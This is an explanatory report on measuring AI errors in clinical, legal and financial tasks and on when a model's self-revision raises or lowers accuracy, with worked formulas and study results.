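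A simulated case leaves out much of a physician's work. Somebody else has already examined the patient and described the findings, and the simulated patient does not forget symptoms or misunderstand questions. In the hardest cases, a generalist would normally call in a specialist, so the figure of 36% does not represent how often a hospital diagnoses such patients correctly. Published cases also tend to have a definite and interesting diagnosis, whereas many real patients have nothing serious, and their main risk is an alarming diagnosis that leads to unnecessary tests. The scores measure only wrong decisions, not whether the system invented facts while reaching a decision or how confident it sounded when it was wrong.

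### Company filings and calculations

Financial questions often require both finding a number and calculating from it. Suppose a bank's AI assistant must calculate a company's sales growth from its annual report. Sales rose from €480 million to €504 million, so the correct answer is 5%. The assistant could invent a sales figure or copy one from the wrong column. It could find both figures but divide the increase by the later year's sales, which gives 4.8%. Or it could answer 5% but leave out a footnote stating that €20 million of the later year's sales came from a business the company had just bought. Without that purchase, growth would have been only 0.8%, which might change a loan officer's decision.

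*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,281 questions that require calculations from companies' earnings reports. A program checked each result against the correct answer. The best system got 61% right, while financial experts with the report in front of them got 91% and people without financial training got 51%. The systems were far simpler than today's assistants, so the human scores are now the more useful result.

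For *FinanceBench* (2023), Islam, Kannappan and colleagues wrote questions about company filings that they intended to be straightforward. They reviewed the answers to 150 of them by hand and found that GPT-4-Turbo, working with a search system, answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time. Wrong answers and refusals have very different consequences for a bank, because an analyst who gets no answer will open the filing but may put a wrong figure into a credit report.

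The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to an agent loop. It has 537 questions written by finance experts, ranging from looking up a figure to building a financial model, and the agent can search the web and the US government's database of company filings. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. An answer can be wrong because the search missed a filing, or because the model misread a table or used the wrong formula, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

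Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the scores are not current error rates for finance. But the scores show that even models given the right documents can make many errors when they have to calculate the answer.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The tests differ in what counts as one item and what counts as an error, so these figures do not show that models are safer in medicine than in law or finance.

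| Test | One item is | An error is | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | A sentence in a clinical note | A hallucination | 1.5% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | A fact in a patient summary | A fact that the detector flags | 11.8% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | A whole emergency summary | At least one hallucination | 42% |
| Microsoft AI | A simulated patient | A wrong diagnosis | 17–20% |
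| Magesh and colleagues | An answer to a legal question | A false statement or an unsupportive source | 17–33% |
| Bigeard and colleagues | A question on company finances | An answer that is not correct | 53% |

Counting hallucinations by note instead of by sentence can raise the reported rate for the same notes by a factor of more than 20. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, and errors in different sentences are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). In practice errors tend to cluster, which would lower the share of affected notes, so one rate can't be converted exactly into the other.

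Researchers also choose how hard the questions are. Prior and colleagues looked for provisions that had recently changed, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes cases because they are unusual. Testing models on hard medical cases and easy legal questions would make them look safer in law than in medicine. To compare fields fairly, researchers would need to test the same models on a random sample of the questions that professionals in each field ask.

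Even then, equal error rates would not mean equal risk. If an assistant tells the homeowner's lawyers that a claim is in time when it is 19 days late, the court will dismiss the lawsuit. A wrong date in a discharge summary may have no effect on the patient, while a wrong dose could be fatal. Only two of the tests in the table, one by Asgari and colleagues and one by Kornblith and colleagues, graded errors by the harm they could do, and they used different scales.

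## When does a round of revision raise accuracy?

A round of revision raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it corrupts. Whether it does depends on the correction rate c (the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right), the corruption rate γ (the share of right answers that it makes wrong) and the share of answers that were right at the start. The same revision step can help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model starts with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to corrupt.

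### Counting the changes

Suppose the law office's assistant answers 2,000 questions about limitation periods and gets 60% right. It then reviews every answer. With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, it corrects 240 of the 800 wrong answers and makes 60 of the 1,200 right ones wrong. It now has 1,380 right answers, an accuracy of 69%.

A better assistant gets 95% of the same 2,000 questions right, and its review again corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right answers wrong. The review therefore corrects 30 of the 100 wrong answers but makes 95 of the 1,900 right answers wrong. That leaves 1,835 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 91.75%.

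In general, let p₀ be the accuracy before the round and p₁ the accuracy after it. The right answers after the round are those that survived, p₀(1 − γ), plus those that the revision corrected, (1 − p₀)c. Subtracting p₀ gives the change:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is exact accounting, not a prediction. It holds for any set of questions, as long as the researcher grades each answer by the same rule before and after the round and calculates both rates from those answers.

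Published accuracy scores usually show only the net change from a round of revision. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, and 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. The round corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong at first, so the correction rate could be anything from 0% (none corrected and eight corrupted) to 100% (all nine corrected and 17 corrupted).

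### The break-even point

Accuracy rises when (1 − p₀)c is larger than p₀γ, which means that

c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 75% accuracy there are three, so c must be more than three times γ for revision to raise accuracy. At 95%, c must be more than 19 times γ. The table applies the rates from the law office, c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, to five starting accuracies.

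| Accuracy before | Multiplier | c needed to break even | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 75% | 3 | 15% | 78.75% |
| 85.7% | 6 | 30% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 91.75% |

At 95% accuracy, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, guarantees a loss even if the revision corrects every error.

Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), two models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B also changed 19% of its right answers to mathematics problems to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it started at 17%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B changed only 5% of its right answers to reading questions to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at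 89%. The same effect may explain why revision in *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, reduced accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same condition and recommend another round only when a model meets it. The condition gives corrections and corruptions equal weight, which may not suit a law office. Zhang gives a version that multiplies the harm from corruption by a chosen weight. If the office thinks spoiling a right answer matters twice as much as correcting a wrong one, c must be more than six times γ at 75% accuracy.

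### What an answer key does

If oracle feedback limits revision to wrong answers, γ is zero and the identity becomes p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c, so accuracy rises whenever c is above zero. With c = 0.30, the weaker assistant improves from 60% to 72%. The better one improves from 95% to 96.5%, a gain of 1.5 points instead of a loss of 3.25.

Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with an answer key, and its score rose from 191 to 195. Reitich notes that GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four answers, because the procedure did not change answers that were already right.

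Such a gain may require little skill. The homeowner's claim was either in time or late, so an assistant that switched its answer whenever the software rejected it would score 100% after one round, even if it knew no law. In ordinary use, however, a checker can reject a right answer by mistake, so γ will usually be above zero.

### Repeated rounds

An agent loop may revise an answer several times. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out what happens if both rates stay the same in every round. They use two scores from an earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The "critique score" is c, and the "confidence level" is 1 − γ, the share of right answers that the model keeps. The confidence level does not measure how sure the model sounds.

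Each round starts from the accuracy that the last one produced:

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)c

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, at L = c/(c + γ). For the law office this is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. The accuracy after t rounds is

pₜ = L − (1 − c − γ)ᵗ × (L − p₀)

With these rates, the factor in brackets is 0.65, so each round closes 35% of the remaining gap between the assistant's accuracy and L, which is 85.7%. Accuracy rises towards L if it starts below that level and falls towards L if it starts above. This is equivalent to the break-even condition, since c exceeds γ × p₀/(1 − p₀) exactly when p₀ is below L.

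| Rounds | Start at 60% | Start at 95% | Start at 60%, with answer key | Start at 95%, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 72.0% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 89.6% | 80.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.8% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy settles at 85.7%, because each further round corrects about 4.3% of all answers and makes another 4.3% wrong. The homeowner's lawyers could therefore receive "late" or "in time" depending on the round at which the loop stopped.

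In the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues, one round of revision on school mathematics problems raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0% and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. If each model kept correcting and introducing errors at its measured rates, repeated revision would bring both to a limit of about 88%, and GPT-4 Turbo would lose its advantage.

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predicted and actual curves matched closely for the combinations they tried, which drew on eight models and eight sets of questions. They also gave Llama3-8B prepared first answers, varying the share that were right from 0% to 100%. Its accuracy ended at the same level each time.

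*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same formula and compares its limit with the final accuracy of a small reasoning model on five sets of mathematics problems. The two differed by an average of 2.88 percentage points. The difference was at most 0.1 points on three of the sets, so it averaged about seven points on the other two. An error that large could reverse the decision about whether to revise, since the better assistant lost only 3.25 points in the first round.

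### One set of problems, two pairings

The identity also applies when the new information comes from another model. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again with the other's worked solution in the prompt, which did not ask for a critique.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
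|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (c = 39.5%) | 263 of 327 (c = 80.4%) |
| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 (γ = 27.2%) | 10 of 173 (γ = 5.8%) |
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 corrected a larger share of its errors than the law office's assistant does, but its accuracy fell by more than 16 points. Even if it had corrected all 81 errors, its accuracy would still have fallen, because it changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones.

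The starting accuracies explain only part of the contrast, because both rates, c and γ, also changed when the models swapped roles. Llama 3.2 was given solutions from a model that was wrong on almost two thirds of the problems, while Mistral was given mostly correct ones. Reitich concludes that c and γ describe a particular procedure, applied to particular questions with particular information in the prompt, rather than a model in general.

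### When the rates change

The one-round identity always holds for the answers used to calculate the rates. Using those rates to predict accuracy on other questions or in later rounds assumes that they will stay about the same, an assumption that fails in several common situations.

**Different questions.** *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from which both rates can be calculated. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite they were as follows.

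| Type of question | c | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles whose answers are easy to check | 58% | 0.7% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning questions | 27% | 23% |
| Multiple-choice questions at expert level | 19% | 52% |

Accuracy rose on all three sets, including the last, where the model started at only 16.5%. The revision procedure was shorter for the puzzles than for the other two sets, which may explain some of the difference. But the two multiple-choice sets used the same procedure, and the corruption rate was still more than twice as high on one as on the other.

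An average rate can therefore mislead if the mix of questions changes. Reitich estimated the rates on one sample of arithmetic problems and used them to predict Mistral's accuracy on another. When both samples had the same mix of simple and complex problems, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. For only simple or only complex problems, they were off by an average of 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level of complexity reduced that to 3.8 points. A law office that measured c and γ mostly on settled rules would have the same difficulty predicting accuracy on questions about recent amendments.

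The wording of a revision prompt can change both how often a model corrects its wrong answers (c) and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones (γ). Yang and colleagues compared three prompts for Llama3-8B across three tests. When they asked the question again, c averaged 29% and γ 9%. A prompt that encouraged the model to trust its answer lowered them to 15% and 4%, while one that told it to look for errors raised them to 49% and 32%. The model corrected the most answers with the error-seeking prompt, but putting the averages into the formula gives an accuracy limit of about 60%, compared with 76% for asking again.

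The procedure around the prompt also affects how many errors revision corrects. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) applied three revision methods to the same 393 wrong answers, and the methods corrected 38.7%, 17.3% and 10.2% of them.

Extra material in the prompt can also make revision less accurate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs, all of which had passed their tests. Revision broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when it also contained material that Mistral had written for the task. Because the experiment included no faulty programs, it can't show whether the material would have helped to fix them.

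**Later rounds.** Rates can change from round to round even if the model treats each kind of error the same way every time. Suppose 100 of the assistant's answers are wrong. Half contain arithmetic slips, which a review corrects 60% of the time, and half rest on an outdated statute, which it never corrects. The first round corrects 30 of the 100, so c is 30%. That leaves 20 slips and 50 errors from the statute. The second round corrects 12 of those 70, so c falls to 17%. Even if an answer key showed the assistant which answers were wrong, it would not reach 100% accuracy, because it would never correct the errors from the statute.

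In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and made almost no progress after that. If it had kept correcting 20% of its remaining errors each round, it would have corrected about 49% after three rounds. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round.

The corruption rate may rise as well. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged after each round whether an answer was right and could leave the loop. As the rounds went on, the models recognised fewer of the remaining right answers. Part of this decline is probably a selection effect, since the right answers still in the loop are those the model has already misjudged.

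By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B. Their setup favoured that result, because in each round the model received only the question and its latest answer. An agent's harness usually appends each step to the prompt, so the model has different information in round five than in round one. *RefineBench* (2025) found that in such a multi-turn test DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn and had trouble keeping its earlier correct answers.

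To apply the break-even condition, the law office would need many closed cases that have known outcomes and resemble its new ones, and would have to run them through the same prompts and number of rounds. If the assistant is 95% accurate, it would get only about ten of 200 closed cases wrong, so correcting one more of them would raise the estimate of c by about ten percentage points.

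## Does a model improve its answers by reviewing them alone?

Intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without any new information, raises accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others. It works best when the model can test an answer against conditions stated in the question. The gains are small and uncertain on questions that depend on specialist knowledge. Some of the larger published gains came from access to an answer key, a poor first prompt or a change in formatting.

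### Self-Refine

The best-known early method is Self-Refine, from 2023. A single model writes an answer, criticises it in response to a second prompt, and rewrites it in response to a third prompt that includes the criticism. The last two steps can be repeated, and the model needs no further training. If the law office's assistant drafted a letter to the homeowner that left out the deadline, its criticism might identify the omission and its rewrite might add the deadline.

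Self-Refine reported that, with models up to GPT-4, revised outputs beat direct ones by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. For programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, the gain was up to 13 points. The method relies on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

### Results without an answer key

Huang and colleagues challenged such results later in 2023. They used question sets on which earlier self-correction methods had shown large gains, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). They ran up to two rounds of review, with and without an answer key.

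| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The review sometimes worked. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the 16 guests will not come. GPT-3.5 reduced the guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9 bags instead of 12. When asked to find problems with its answer, it corrected the mistake. Across all the GSM8K problems, though, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

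Earlier studies had reported gains on the same questions because they used oracle feedback, in which software checks the model's answers against the answer key. Guessing alone could produce much of such a gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If GPT-3.5 replaced each rejected answer with a random choice from the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would correct half of its errors and raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual score with oracle feedback was 89.7%.

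Huang and colleagues also objected to the first prompt in one of the Self-Refine experiments. The model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt told the model to look for missing ones. In the original experiment, revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to ask clearly for every word, GPT-3.5 used 82% of them in its first answer, and revision then lowered the share to 75%.

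They suggest that a well-prompted model gives its best answer the first time. A request for criticism adds text to the prompt but no information, so it can cause the model to change that answer. Their argument depends on the model using everything it knows on the first attempt, which their critics disputed.

### What counts as a fair test

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the right knowledge, so a second look can help. They blamed the losses on leading prompts and random sampling. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers "field" when asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. When asked to find problems with that answer, it reasons that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally whether the answer is the most appropriate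 one, it keeps "field".

With neutral wording and a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token each time, revision no longer hurt GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. Accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00% (one more correct answer out of 1,221) when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% (seven more) when it gave its reasons first.

The reply shows that a leading prompt can greatly reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence that self-correction helps. Accuracy can also fall with a neutral prompt and zero temperature. When Huang and colleagues ran Llama-2 at temperature zero with the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation," its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 64% to 24% after one round of self-correction.

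Kamoi and colleagues argue that, in a fair test, the first answer should be the best the model can give with all the instructions and information available at the revision stage. By this standard, some other Self-Refine tests were unfair too, because the first prompt contained examples that did not match the task while the revision prompt contained suitable ones. Researchers who report that self-correction fails should likewise have used a strong review prompt.

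Kamoi and colleagues set aside tests with answer keys or weak first prompts and found no major study in which a prompted model corrected its own answers on general tasks. Models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable criticism, but they had trouble producing it themselves. The survey identifies four conditions under which correction can succeed.

- **The answer is easy to verify.** In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check the result by doing the sum.
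- **The answer splits into parts.** If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each birthplace separately.
- **Reliable feedback comes from outside**, for example from running a program.
- **A developer trains the model to correct answers**, often with more than 100,000 examples.

A model that reviews its work alone, without special training, can improve its answers only when they are easy to verify or the task can be split into separate parts. Even then, it may not improve them. It is easy to check whether a text contains 30 given words, but when the first prompt was clear, GPT-3.5's revised texts included fewer of the words than its original texts.

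### Results from newer models

The survey covered work up to May 2024. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later compared several correction methods on one benchmark, CorrectBench. The table gives the average change in percentage points for three methods that use no outside information. One is RCI, whose prompts Huang and colleagues had adapted. Another is chain-of-verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its draft.

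| Questions | First answer | RCI | Chain-of-verification | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | +1.4 | +18.9 | +22.1 |
| AQUA (quantitative reasoning) | 61.2% | +5.9 | +9.9 | +8.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7% | −5.3 | +4.3 | not tested |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 75.1% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +6.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8% | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 |
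| GSM8K | 86.5% | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 |

These results are much more favourable than those from 2023, but they depend on the method. RCI lowered accuracy on four of the seven sets. Reflexion, which the researchers ran without the outside tools it normally uses, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six sets they tried. Each set had only about 100 questions, so a single model's score of 80% could be off by eight points by chance, and gains of one or two points are weak evidence of improvement.

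The gains on GPQA are large partly because the models started so low. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, well above the average first score of 18.6%. Qwen2.5-72B, a capable model, scored under 10%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the scoring software failed to parse many of the first answers. If so, revision may have corrected the format of those answers rather than their scientific content.

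Tie and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review answers that they had already sorted into right and wrong. With chain-of-verification, it corrected 41% of the wrong answers and changed 7.5% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the rates for each question set also applied to Claude's own first answers, revision would raise its accuracy by about 19 percentage points on GPQA, from 32%, but by less than half a point on AQUA and HotpotQA, where it started above 80%.

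Models trained to reason improved little when they reviewed their own answers. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues classify as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original accuracy on most test sets. Tie and colleagues suggest that such a model already checks its work while it reasons, leaving fewer errors for a separate review to correct.

### Logic puzzles and expert questions

Stav and colleagues (June 2026) chose tasks where they expected review to help. One was a logic puzzle called SAT, in which the model receives a list of conditions such as "x₁₄ or x₁₉ is true" and must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. That gives 524,288 possible combinations, but checking one means reading only 40 lines. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning,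 whose answers are much harder to check.

| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after | Expert questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (puzzles), Gemini 2.5 Pro (expert) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

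On the puzzles, revision removed an average of about 66% of the original errors, and no model changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of all items. This is the clearest evidence that a model can correct itself without help. It also supports the condition from the earlier survey, since the review prompt included an instruction to check each line of the puzzle.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its answers to the 161 expert questions, it corrected 17 wrong answers (10.56% of the total) and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones (9.32%), a difference that could easily be chance. It corrected only 16% of the answers that had been wrong, but changed 27% of those that had been right to wrong ones.

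The weaker models gained more on the expert questions, but they also started lower. If a question has five options, random guessing scores 20%. Four of the five models started below 17%, so they would gain even if they replaced their answers with random guesses.

### Mixed results across 29 models

Zhang's study of September 2026 covers a wider range of models, all with downloadable weights, but its tasks are closer to ordinary tests. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

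| Task | Combinations tested | Accuracy fell in |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from correlations) | 26 | 9 |

Some gains were very large, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56% to 84% on Corr2Cause. Others look doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K from a starting accuracy of 17%. But Tie and colleagues measured 82% for the same model's first answers to the same kind of problems, so the first attempts in Zhang's test were probably far below what the model could do.

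The study also supports part of the earlier argument about wording. Eleven models revised the same BoolQ answers under five instructions. Every instruction lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to change an answer caused more errors than corrections.

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, software could try to predict when to use it. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 81% with no revision, 72% when every answer was revised and 86% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier left accuracy at 56%, missing the entire 28-point gain from revision. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it had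 not seen in training.

### When revision repairs only the format

Researchers usually use software to extract the final answer from a model's response. If the response reaches its length limit before the answer, or gives the answer in an unexpected format, the software marks it wrong. A second attempt may give the same answer in a format the software can read, and this is then counted as a correction.

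Suppose the law office tests its assistant on 100 old cases. The assistant gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and in the other 20 its text breaks off before the conclusion. When it reviews its work, it completes all 20 unfinished texts, 15 of them correctly. Among the other 80 cases, it corrects three wrong answers and changes four right ones to wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, but in the 80 cases that already had an answer, the number of right answers falls from 60 to 59.

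Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, divide a change in accuracy in this way:

Δ_total = Δ_content + Δ_recovered + Δ_lost

- **Δ_content** comes from questions with a readable answer both times. In the example it is −1 point.
- **Δ_recovered** comes from answers that became readable, here +15 points.
- **Δ_lost** comes from right answers that became unreadable, here zero.

They applied this to small and medium-sized models in 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 combinations where a meaningful share of first answers was unreadable, format had a larger effect than content. Changing the prompts could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain for the same model and task, while the effect of content stayed small.

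A change in format can hide a real change in a model's answer, so Chen and colleagues took the reasoning that the models had already written and forced each model to end it with a readable answer. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content part, so format explains most of that gap. In five smaller tests on two much larger models, the content part was exactly zero, although total gains reached 27.5 points. The smallest models did change their answers, often for the worse.

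Readable answers are useful when a harness has to act on them, but a developer can get them by enforcing the format or allowing longer outputs. The length limit also affected one of Zhang's tests, where it cut off about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first reasoning texts on GSM8K.

A comparison can also mislead when the first prompt gives the model less room to reason than the revision prompt does. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no facts about the task. But on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they first asked for an exact short answer or a letter, then included "You may think step by step" in the final prompt. Part of the gain may come from this permission to reason. On the tasks without answer options, DeepSeek V3.1 gained almost 12 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, gained 1.4. The expert questions avoided this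 problem because the researchers requested detailed reasoning in the first prompt.

In CorrectBench, asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt raised average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, about as much as Self-Refine or chain-of-verification did. But it lowered the score on programming tasks by almost 13 points.

### Open answers and fixed options

Whether a model chooses from options or writes its own answer also affects how it revises. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without options. In one set, the models had to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The other set contained questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The models revised their answers for up to five rounds.

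Without answer options, accuracy rose quickly in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell as later revisions replaced right answers with wrong ones. With options, the models changed few answers, so they kept most of their right ones but seldom corrected a wrong one. Accuracy was higher with options on the pronoun questions and higher without them on the misconception questions.

Revision can lower accuracy even when the model chooses from fixed options. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, probably because the wrong options are often plausible and the prompt told it to look for problems. The more consistent finding is that revision helps less when there are options. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Stav and colleagues measured an average gain of 6 points on tasks without options and less than 2 points on tasks with them, although these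 were different tasks.

A model may also revise too readily when there is no single right answer. In a version of the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue almost 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often, and their scores improved slightly.

### Which tasks gain from a review

Ease of checking is the best-supported predictor of a gain from self-review. Besides the logic puzzles, Stav and colleagues compared 23 types of task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two language models rated how easy each type was to check and how much reasoning it required. The rank correlation with the average gain was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

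Revision raised scores by 16 points on puzzles about matching people to attributes using a list of clues, and by 13 on problems that combine times and dates. It lowered them by about 4 points on film recommendations and 3 on recognising sarcasm, two tasks that require little reasoning and offer nothing definite to check. But completing sequences of brackets, the task rated easiest to check, gained only 3 points, and a geometry task that needs a lot of reasoning lost 2.

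The link with reasoning is less certain than the link with checking. The first prompt discouraged written reasoning, so tasks that need it would improve on a second attempt even if the model never found an error. The logic puzzles are better evidence because their first prompt asked the model to analyse the formula, and the second answers still contained far fewer errors.

Review is also more likely to improve accuracy when the starting accuracy is low, as the break-even condition implies, but such a gain does not mean that the model is good at finding errors. If a clearer first prompt would raise the starting accuracy, the developer can use one and may no longer need the review.

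## Why do models miss their own errors, and does training help?

Models often detect that an answer is wrong but fail to find a better one. They also correct an error less often when it is in their own output than when a user presents it. Training helps mainly by improving first answers and stopping models from changing correct answers to wrong ones. It helps less with correcting answers that were wrong to begin with.

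### Noticing, locating and replacing

To correct an answer, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the fault and replace it with something right. The homeowner's assistant might flag its deadline as odd and trace the problem to the three-year period, but fail to replace it with the new period of two years. Comparing accuracy before and after a review doesn't show which step failed.

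Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, distinguished noticing an error from replacing it with a correct answer. Five models answered 709 multiple-choice questions that asked which line of reasoning led to a given answer to a mathematics problem. When the models reviewed their choices, they changed wrong ones roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could notice errors to some extent, but their accuracy hardly changed.

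Self-correction can lower accuracy even when a model is more likely to change its wrong answers than its right ones, because a changed wrong answer may still be wrong, while changing a right answer always makes it wrong. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. It changes 60 wrong answers, and if a third of those become correct, it gains 20. It also loses the 40 right answers it changes, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

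In another condition, the researchers told each model whether its answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option.

| Model | First answers right | Gain over plain self-reflection | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 3.5 points | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 5.9 points | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 7.4 points | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 6.5 points | 37.2% |
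| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 1.1 points | 41.3% |

A model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the other three options would repair 33.3% of its errors. GPT-4o did no better than that, and Mistral and Llama did much worse, so they must often have kept the rejected answer or switched to another wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the largest share of its errors but gained least because it had few to repair. Part of every model's gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time once they knew the answers were right.

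The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The plain self-reflection prompt presented the model's answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which encourages changes. The other prompt called it "your previous answer".

The models were much worse at noticing their own errors on a task without a definite method. When they estimated a film review's score from 1 to 10, they changed wrong estimates only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

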